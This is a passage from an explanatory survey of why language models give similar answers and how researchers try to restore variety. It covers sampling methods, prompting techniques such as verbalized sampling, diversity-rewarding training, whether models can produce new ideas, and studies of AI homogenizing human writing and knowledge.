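In the example above, with a temperature of 2 and $m$ at 0.05, applying this rule after the temperature removes all the unsuitable tokens and keeps the five good alternatives, which then have a 33% chance in total. Applying it before the temperature removes the alternatives too, so the model always gives the most likely token.

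*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, reported that it beat top-p in both quality and diversity when people rated creative writing produced at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), a critique led by Schaeffer, reanalysed the ratings and found no advantage in either, or in the trade-off between them. It also reported that the original analysis had left out a third of the scores. Min-p's developers then added a second human study, but the critique found that min-p led there mainly at high temperatures, where every method scored worse than at temperature 1.

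*Top-H Decoding* (2025) gives min-p some support. It used GPT-4o as the judge and found that text sampled with top-p became incoherent at high temperatures, while min-p text stayed more coherent. Both results can be right, because min-p may make a very high temperature less harmful without giving anyone a good reason to use one.

The dispute matters because Jiang and colleagues used min-p as their sampling method to try to increase variety. They found that the answers stayed very similar and concluded that developers need to fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p may not increase variety at all, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies. They also point out that changing a prompt requires almost no resources, and that a company can do this within its product without involving users.

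### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The best-known prompting method is verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their theory of typicality bias. Their standard prompt is an instruction to write five possible responses, each with a numerical probability, and to sample them at random from either the full distribution or its tails, where each response should have a probability below 0.10. The user's request, such as one for a short story about a bear, follows unchanged.

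Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes one response dominate for each prompt, but that the kind of response depends on the request. If someone asks for a joke about coffee, the dominant response is the most familiar joke, whereas if they ask for five jokes with their probabilities, it is a plausible distribution of jokes that includes less familiar ones.

In one test, models were asked to name US states. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave for each state, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of training text. Requests for one state at a time mostly produced the same few states, such as California and Texas.

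In creative writing, verbalized sampling raised embedding diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. When a model was asked to continue "Without a goodbye," ordinary prompting produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes from her bed. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from an old friend, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

Zhang and colleagues also tried verbalized sampling on Tülu 3 70B after DPO. The model's poems kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity with ordinary prompts and 66.8% with verbalized sampling, so much of the variety that seemed lost in fine-tuning was still available. Some of the remaining third may have come from the base model's mistakes rather than from good poems.

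A simpler explanation for these results is that a model writing a list can avoid repeating its earlier answers because they are in its context. Human ratings allow a comparison between verbalized sampling and a plain request for a list. Thirty people per task rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
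|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list produced nearly all of the improvement. For poems and stories, the request for probabilities seems to have added something.

Other researchers have found less benefit from the probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions with many valid ones. A plain list covered 92.8% of the valid answers, and one with probabilities covered 87.2%. With a small Llama model, the list with probabilities did slightly better. In *Gacha Decoding* (2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues also found that plain lists often did better than verbalized sampling. They suggest this is because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 responses per request, far more than earlier studies had.

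Verbalized sampling can also lower quality. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard version did so, mostly in smaller models. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested the version that asks for answers from the tails, and the score from an automated judge fell from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for the larger GPT-5.4.

### Asking for something unusual

A user could also ask for originality. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the prompt "Write a metaphor about [topic]" with 12 topics and 15 models, collecting 50 answers for each combination. One rewording only added the word "creative". Another gave the model the role of a poet known for startling imagery. A third told the model to work out which metaphor most language models would write and then choose a different approach.

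All five rewordings made the embeddings more diverse. Among the answers that a model could sort by idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant.

This result leaves open whether the rewordings produced new ideas. The share of answers that couldn't be classified rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and those answers may include both the most original metaphors and the most confused ones. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so we can't tell which kind was more common.

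Parikh ran a simpler test on the 44 models in an earlier version of the One-Word Census. The models gave 12 different answers when asked to name an unusual fruit, and four when asked to name any fruit. But 44% of the unusual-fruit answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, so two independent answers would match nearly a third of the time. For the ordinary request, they would match about 70% of the time, based on the full census, in which 83% of answers were apple.

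Asking a model for something unusual does increase variety, but that request also has a default answer. It works well for one person who wants something other than the usual answer, and less well if thousands of people make the same request. Adding details to a prompt, as Xie and Xie suggest, avoids this problem only if different users add different details.

### Letting dice make the choices

Models can list many options, but they choose among them badly. The method that Geng and colleagues call Gacha Decoding therefore leaves the choosing to a random-number generator:

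1. The model lists the decisions that will shape its answer. For a story about a dog, these might be the setting, the dog's role and the narrator.
2. For the first decision, the model lists several different options, and the generator picks one with equal probability.
3. The model lists options for the next decision in light of the choices already made. A story set in ancient Rome might offer gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate.
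4. After the last decision, the model proposes several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the answer.

Geng and colleagues used the Vendi score, an effective number of different responses, to measure variety. They counted only responses whose quality was above 95% of the average quality for ordinary prompting. With 256 responses per request from Claude Opus 4.8, the dice method scored 7.1 times as high as ordinary prompting on open-ended chat requests.

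In one test, the model had to choose at random from its own list without the random-number generator. Its variety score on chat requests fell from 10.61 to 5.34 because it tended to pick options from the middle of the list. The model had written the options in both cases, so about half of the variety depended on using the generator to choose among them.

Randomising ideas also worked much better than randomising words. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, ordinary sampling scored 5.25 on creative writing and the dice method scored 9.44. Sampling at a temperature of 3 from the 20 most probable tokens scored 0.44, because hardly any of the stories were good enough to count. The dice method still produced varied outputs when the software always took the most probable token, so the variety didn't have to come from the model's own probabilities.

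Variety of this kind isn't realistic, though. If a model lists ten trees and one is chosen by rolling a die, a baobab on the list is as likely to be chosen as an oak, so the method is no use for simulating what people would say. It also takes many more steps than a single request.

### Answers a model can no longer give

These methods all depend on the model's ability to produce an alternative when prompted, and fine-tuning can damage that ability. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned models on everyday decisions with two reasonable answers. In each run, the training favoured one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism.

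The models soon gave the favoured kind of answer to nearly every new question. With more training, they increasingly gave it even when the prompt told them to answer from the other side. To find out why, Dierking and colleagues showed the models both answers and asked which one expressed a given view. The models failed this test on most of the questions where they had failed to follow the instruction. They had mostly lost the ability to match answers to views, rather than recognising the right answer and refusing to give it.

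Even then, further training on the recognition questions alone restored much of the models' ability to take the other side, while mostly preserving their default answers. That training supplied information about both views, so the recovery doesn't prove that the ability had been intact all along. The original training was also deliberately one-sided, unlike that of commercial models, so the experiment shows that uncommon answers can become hard to reach by prompting, but not how often this happens in practice.

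### Training that rewards variety

Developers can also train for variety directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each answer separately, so five copies of a good joke all earn the full reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, score each answer relative to the others instead. Their method, Darling, samples eight answers to a prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which ones mean the same thing. The reward for an answer is

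$$\text{quality} \times \text{share of the other answers that differ from it}$$

Suppose two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug" and have a quality of 0.9, while the other two each differ from all the rest and have a quality of 0.7. The method multiplies each joke's quality by the fraction of the other jokes it differs from. Each bug joke differs from two of the three others, so its reward is 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. The other two jokes each get a reward of 0.7, so training favours them. A joke with a quality of zero gets a reward of zero, however unusual it is.

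This table shows results for two Llama models. Quality is the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4o compares answers. DivPO is an earlier method that trains a model on pairs of answers, where the preferred answer is the most unusual of the good ones.

| Model and training | Different answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 48.7% |
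| With DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| With Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| With Darling | 4.26 | 80.4% |

The training method DivPO kept much more variety than ordinary reinforcement learning but lowered quality by about 5 percentage points. Another method, Darling, improved both variety and quality. Li and colleagues attribute the better quality to exploration, since a model that tries more kinds of answer during training can discover better ones.

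One of the Darling paper's examples suggests a drawback that the win rate doesn't measure. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets and wants no explanation. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. After training with Darling, it suggests Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. These suggestions are more varied and arguably better, but each comes with a paragraph of reasons that the user had asked the model to leave out.

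In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) reward variety in genre, style, tone and names, but only for stories above a minimum quality. On average, their method scored more than 9% higher than other methods on measures of diversity, without a loss of overall quality.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to try to prevent the loss of variety instead of repairing it. Each pretraining document is preceded by a short description of features such as its topic and characters. During SFT, the model learns to write good answers that fit a description, but the training doesn't adjust how it predicts the descriptions. When someone asks for a story, the model first writes a description, drawn from the wide range it learned in pretraining, and then a story to match.

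On a story test, this closed about 85% of the gap in variety between a conventionally fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model. But it requires changes to pretraining, so it can't help existing models. In existing Llama and Qwen models, Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once increased variety, but not to the base models' level.

Training a model for variety on one task can make it less creative on others. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small Llama model to match the spread of people's answers to questions from the game show Family Feud. The model's answers to new questions came closer to the human distribution, but it lost some creative ability on unrelated tasks.

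### When variety is unwanted

For a question with one right answer, more variety means more mistakes. Suppose a model is 99% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If a verbalized sampling prompt requests answers with probabilities below 0.10, only wrong answers fit. Zhang and colleagues report that the method didn't reduce factual accuracy, and that nearly all of its responses were correct on questions with at least 20 valid answers. But in that second test, the model could vary its answers without making mistakes because each question had many correct ones.

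Developers also narrow models' answers on purpose, to make harmful ones rare. A predictable default is useful when the user has given no details, as long as the model departs from it when it should. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products by default but switches once it learns the user is vegan.

When a request leaves only some choices open, the dice method can vary just those, because the model lists its decisions before making them.

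## Whether a model that favours common answers can produce new ideas

Whether a model can produce anything new depends first on what counts as new. Recovering varied answers from it doesn't settle the question, because answers can be varied without being new.

### New text and new ideas

Nearly every long answer from a language model is a new text. The lowest figure that Yang and colleagues report is 1.2 effective options per token, and even at that rate a 100-token answer would have about 80 million effective versions. Most of them would express the same few ideas in slightly different words.

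The advertising experiment by Keon and colleagues shows that text can have almost entirely new wording without new ideas. They had models expand one-line summaries into full advertising concepts, then compared the results with the original advertisements. At least 99% of the four-word sequences in the longest versions did not occur in the originals, but the new wording was often stale. For example, a model added the phrase "an oasis hidden in an ancient forest" to a plain proposal for a documentary about a health retreat.

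*Echoes in AI* (2025) gives a similar example, in which GPT-4 continues the first part of a short story by Kafka. The continuations count as novel by one standard, but readers find them conventional, while Kafka's own ending seems unusual.

A new idea can also be worthless, as GPT-2's migrating "umidauda" were. Creativity research therefore usually requires both novelty and usefulness, and Doshi and Hauser (2024) do the same in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. For short stories, they take usefulness to mean that a story suits its readers and that a publisher might want to develop it into a book.

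Every long text a model writes is improbable, and nearly every one is new. People disagree about whether a model can produce ideas that are both new and valuable.

### The argument against novelty

Keon and colleagues trace the dispute back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that machines "originate nothing". The modern argument has two premises:

1. A language model reproduces the distribution of its training text.
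2. New ideas are improbable under that distribution.

People conclude from these two premises that a model won't produce new ideas. The conclusion also needs a third premise, which they rarely state, that improbable outputs practically never appear.

The first premise is ambiguous. If it means that models repeat passages they have seen, it is false for nearly all long outputs. If it means that a model's probabilities match those of human writing, it doesn't rule out novelty, because human writing includes new ideas. A model that matched human writing perfectly would occasionally produce new ideas, about as often as people write them down.

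Real models don't match human writing that well, and fine-tuning usually moves them further from it.

The second premise is true of any particular new idea and a fixed prompt, but there are many possible new ideas. If a million of them each have a probability of one in a billion, an answer has about a one in a thousand chance of containing one. The probability also depends on what the model has already written. Suppose an idea requires five unusual choices, each with a probability of 10%. A model that goes straight to the answer will make all five once in 100,000 attempts on average. If it first works through the problem in a way that raises each probability to 50%, it will make all five once in 32 attempts.

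### Why "interpolation" is a poor description

A geometric version of the argument is that neural networks only interpolate, meaning they fill in the gaps between their training examples. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested this in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, using a standard definition. A new point is an interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the data, the set of all weighted averages of the data points with non-negative weights. For points on a line, the hull runs from the lowest to the highest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

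With many dimensions, hardly any new point is inside the hull. To be inside, a point must at least avoid setting a record, high or low, on any feature. Suppose a collection has 1,000 texts with 1,000 unrelated features. The chance that one more text sets no record on a given feature is 999 in 1,001, so the chance that it sets none at all is

$$\left(\frac{999}{1001}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.135$$

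About 86% of new texts would therefore be more extreme than all the others in at least one respect. Most of the remaining 14% would also be outside the hull, because a text can be outside it without being the most extreme in any single respect.

For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that new points tend to fall inside the hull only if the number of data points exceeds roughly

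$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

This result is for very large $d$, but it gives an idea of the scale. For 100 dimensions, the formula gives 11 trillion points, nearly twice the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining. For 1,000 dimensions, it gives about $3 \times 10^{147}$.

They also tested three collections of images, using the 512 features computed by a trained image-recognition network. With 10 of the features, 90% to 95% of new images were inside the hull of the training images. With 30, 0% to 14% were.

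*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) replies that images often lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than they appear to have. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated this objection and tested points on a single curve that bends through many dimensions, but the number of examples needed still grew exponentially. The reply still has some force, because people who say that a model interpolates may mean that it moves along such a surface from one familiar example to another, and a routine blend of two examples can lie outside the hull.

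Extrapolation in this geometric sense is also too easy to count as creativity, since an ordinary new photograph of a cat would usually qualify as extrapolation. The result therefore rebuts a bad argument that models cannot produce new ideas, but it is not good evidence that they can.

### Searching and checking

The third premise, that improbable outputs practically never appear, fails when a model can try many times. The chance of getting an idea at least once in $n$ independent attempts is $1 - (1-p)^n$, where $p$ is its probability on each attempt. An idea with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts and a 95% chance within 30,000, but someone or something then has to find it among thousands of other outputs.

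The checking has to be very accurate. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good, and a checker always accepts good ideas but also wrongly accepts one in every thousand bad ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it will accept on average one good idea and about ten bad ones, so only about 1 in 11 accepted ideas is good. A program that checks formal proofs makes almost no such mistakes, but advertising has no equivalent. A creative director who spent ten seconds on each of 10,000 slogans would need about 28 hours and might still pick the wrong one.

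The attempts also have to differ. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can find an idea, with each attempt succeeding once in a thousand, and a 90% chance that it can't because of its habits. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts succeeds is now only about 10%. Similar outputs are therefore an obstacle to novelty, because repeating a conventional approach 10,000 times is hardly better than trying it once.

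### How reinforcement learning changes the odds

Unlike search, training on checked results changes the model's probabilities. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the target distribution multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If a problem has one correct answer with an original probability of 1 in 10,000, its odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Its probability in the target distribution is then 69%, so an answer the original model rarely gave becomes the most likely one.

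However, training can only reward answers the model produces. With 16 attempts at the problem, the chance of seeing an answer this rare is 0.16%, so training will usually miss it. Training on easier problems can help. Suppose a hard problem requires two unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so that the model takes both once in a million attempts. If easier problems teach it to take the first step half the time, it will reach the full solution once in 2,000 attempts, which is often enough for a search to find it.

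For tasks with checkable results, the first premise no longer describes how developers train models. It is more accurate when the reward comes from people's preferences, which may favour familiar answers.

### Two mathematical results

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when $n$ points lie in a plane. A square grid with unit spacing has nearly $2n$ such pairs. Erdős found that a grid with a well-chosen spacing has slightly more, and he conjectured that no arrangement has many more. More exactly, his conjecture is that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of pairs stays below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough.

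In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). For some fixed $\delta > 0$, the proof shows that there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with more than $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances. The proof was new and answered a question that had been open for 80 years, and its result contradicted what Erdős had expected.

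The second result concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity computed from its derivatives, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Work with Anthropic's model Fable produced a counterexample, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

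One can verify a counterexample of this kind by computing the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. Finding one is much harder. As an invented example, suppose a program tried only sets of three polynomials in three variables, with degree at most 6 and every coefficient equal to −1, 0 or 1. It would still have about $10^{120}$ candidates to check. The calculation about 10,000 attempts applies to an idea with a chance of 1 in 10,000, not 1 in $10^{120}$. If brute force was unlikely to succeed, something must have directed the search towards promising candidates, so the number of attempts can't fully explain the result.

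The claim that language models cannot produce new and valuable ideas is therefore false, at least in mathematics. McBride argued that their architecture makes scientific breakthroughs impossible, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. This work does not require an unreleased model, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that this later, publicly available model has also helped solve long-open problems in mathematics.

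### Where models still reuse old ideas

A model may be able to produce new ideas without doing so regularly. Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task.

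In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These habits fit the account of search above, because a model that stops at its first attempt isn't searching, and one that prefers its own work to something better is bad at judging results. In mathematics, a proof checker or a calculation can make up for that bad judgement, but nothing similar exists for a research plan.

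*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of novelty. Human researchers had recently invented Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had never seen the technique to find an improvement of their own that would match it. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the technique's gain.

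This is a demanding comparison, because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had already succeeded. Many human researchers given the same task and budget would probably have fallen short too. The comparison also covers only one technique. But the models could check their ideas against a measurable result, which helps a search, and they still didn't find a comparable idea.

### The advertising experiment

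To test their claim that models drift towards mediocrity, Keon and colleagues had six models shorten each of 1,045 advertising ideas by about 35%, 70% and 95%. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then expanded the shortest versions back into full ideas.

As the texts got shorter, the imaginative parts tended to disappear first. One idea for car sensors featured "tree people" who suddenly move, but the shortest version kept only the message that the sensors detect what the driver can't see. In a closer look at 25 advertisements, the survival score in the shortest versions was 0.28 for emotional phrases and 0.33 for metaphors, compared with 0.61 for references to the brand.

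A person who had to reduce an advertisement to a sentence or two would probably also keep the product and drop the tree people. Keon and colleagues did not compare the models with people, so these results don't show that models are unusually bad at keeping creative details. Slogans had the highest survival score, 0.83, although the researchers counted them among the creative elements.

The expansion stage has a more serious problem. It measures success by similarity to the original, so a brilliant new campaign would score as badly as a dull one. Nobody could work out from a sentence about car sensors that the original contained tree people. The models' full-length versions scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 means identical in meaning. When the models also received three or four short phrases from the original, the scores rose to between 0.30 and 0.43, as expected, since the phrases restored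 some of the missing information.

The wording the models chose when they were free to invent is the experiment's best evidence, and it shows that they had strong habits. In a sample of 100 expanded advertisements, 71% of the added ideas were metaphors, and across the full set, phrases such as "whisper secrets" and "endless possibilities" appeared for very different products. These habits don't prove that the models were incapable of anything else, and phrases from the originals led to a more even mix of metaphors, slogans, emotional appeals and visual ideas.

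### Better stories that are more alike

A piece of writing can be new to its reader while adding little to what already exists. For this reason, Xie and Xie worry that people who use the same model get better ideas individually but fewer distinct ones as a group.

Doshi and Hauser tested this by having 293 people each write an eight-sentence story for young readers. One group had no help, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Doshi and Hauser also compared each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. This table shows the changes relative to writers without AI.

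| Measure | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, rated by readers | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness, rated by readers | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Readers found the stories more novel, although the stories were also more alike. Both can be true because each reader saw only six stories and judged them against their own expectations, so a twist that recurs in dozens of stories can still surprise every reader who sees it only once.

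The increase in similarity was small. On a scale from 0 to 100, stories written without AI spanned 8.1 points, and the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Writers with access to five ideas produced more novel stories than writers with access to one, and their stories were no more alike.

Less creative writers, as measured by the Divergent Association Task, benefited most. With up to five AI ideas, their stories scored up to 10.7% higher on novelty and 22.6% higher on enjoyment. This put them level with the most creative writers, whose scores hardly changed. AI therefore reduced the spread in quality by raising the less creative writers' scores rather than pulling everyone's towards the average.

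The experiment used a model from 2023 and gave writers only opening ideas. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma because each writer gains from using AI while the group loses some variety.

### How much sameness AI adds

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies of this question, with 61 separate measurements. Each study compared people who used generative AI with people who didn't. The average effect was d = 0.334, according to the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). This means that works made with AI were more alike by about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a random work made with AI would be more like its group than a random work made without it 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

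An earlier analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found that AI reduced the diversity of ideas by much more, 0.86 on nearly the same scale, but it described the data for this part of the analysis as limited. The newer estimate is probably more accurate.

In *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, Dolan (2026) explains that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker for open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A few of the studies gave people new tasks after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas still seemed more alike than usual. Dolan notes that this result, like the one for work outside the laboratory, depends on a small number of studies.

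How people use AI also affects how similar the results are. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024) compared several ways for people and AI to share the work of writing a story. When people still took part in finding ideas and outlining, the stories' genre mixes were not significantly more similar than those of stories written without AI.

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) tracked stories over many rounds in networks made up of people, AI models, or both. The AI-only network's stories were the most diverse at first but became less diverse over time. The mixed network's stories started about as diverse as the human-only network's and ended as the most diverse of the three. Most other experiments measure a single use of AI, so they would not detect a change like this.

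In visual art, *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* reports that creators who adopted image generators contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't. A group can therefore add more new ideas in total even if its works become more alike on average, because the total depends on the number of rare works, while average similarity depends on all the works.

### Writing styles since ChatGPT

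Laboratory studies can't show whether writing in general has changed. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, looks for such changes and uses more than 880,000 texts in all. To find the trend over time, it measures how much the complexity of writing varied each month in 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 local news articles from Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. The data run from January 2018 to November 2024, or to November 2023 for Patch.

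They looked for an immediate change when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and for a change in the trend afterwards. They also tested whether the share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written helped predict later changes in variety.

| Texts | Immediate change | Trend after ChatGPT | AI use predicts variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | Not significant | Downward shift | Yes |
| Patch news | Large drop | Downward shift | No |
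| Computer science abstracts | Not significant | Steeper decline than before | Yes |

Only the news articles show the sharp drop after ChatGPT's release that Axios described. They are also the only texts for which AI use didn't predict the change, so something else, such as a new editorial practice, may have caused the drop. A gradual decline is better supported because it appears in all three collections, though the abstracts were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT.

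An experiment by Sourati and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. In the statistically significant results, the variance in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, which means the standard deviation fell by 11% to 29%. However, when Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111, although this increase was not statistically significant on their main test.

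The rewritten texts kept nearly all of their meaning, with 87% of the similarity scores above 0.95, so the study shows a loss of variety in style, not in ideas. The lost variety still carried information about the authors, since programs that predict an author's age group, personality or politics from a text became less accurate after the rewriting. Their predictions also shifted systematically. For example, they more often classified Republican authors as Democrats and younger authors as older.

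### Facts from chatbots and from web search

People also learn from models, so a narrow set of answers could affect what they know as well as how they write. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims models make about a topic. They gave 27 models 200 kinds of request, such as a request for an essay, on each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Berlin Wall. A program split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

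Wright and colleagues measured the effective number of claims, which is the number of equally common claims that would have the same entropy as the sample. Larger samples contain more rare claims, so they reduced the samples to similar completeness before comparing them.

The baseline was up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. These web pages had an average effective number of 3,110 claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model, so web search was 18.7% more varied than GPT-5. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the correct figure is 15.7%. Both percentages are minimums because the method understates the variety of the web pages.

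For most models, the difference was much larger. A typical model that answered from memory had an effective number of about 940. Giving models passages from web pages to use in their answers added about 660. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect this is because larger models memorise more.

Wright and colleagues found that each model's claims became more varied over time, except in the Qwen family. Patel and colleagues compared models with one another and found that they are growing more alike. Both findings can be true, because each model could make a wider range of claims while sharing more of them with other models.

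The comparison with search describes what people could find rather than what any one person reads, since few people open 40 web pages or ask a chatbot about the same topic in 200 ways. A larger number of claims is also not always better, because the measure counts false claims as much as true ones. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that it needs to be considered alongside accuracy and relevance.

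Which claims a model leaves out may matter more than how many. For eight countries, Wright and colleagues compared models' claims about local people and events with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local-language ones. For the other three, there was no significant difference. The requests were in English, so the comparison doesn't show what someone asking in the local language would learn.

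Giving models web pages helped more for countries whose topics returned more varied search results, with a correlation of 0.73. This benefit will shrink if models fill the web with their own text, because later models that search it will find fewer claims they couldn't have made from memory.
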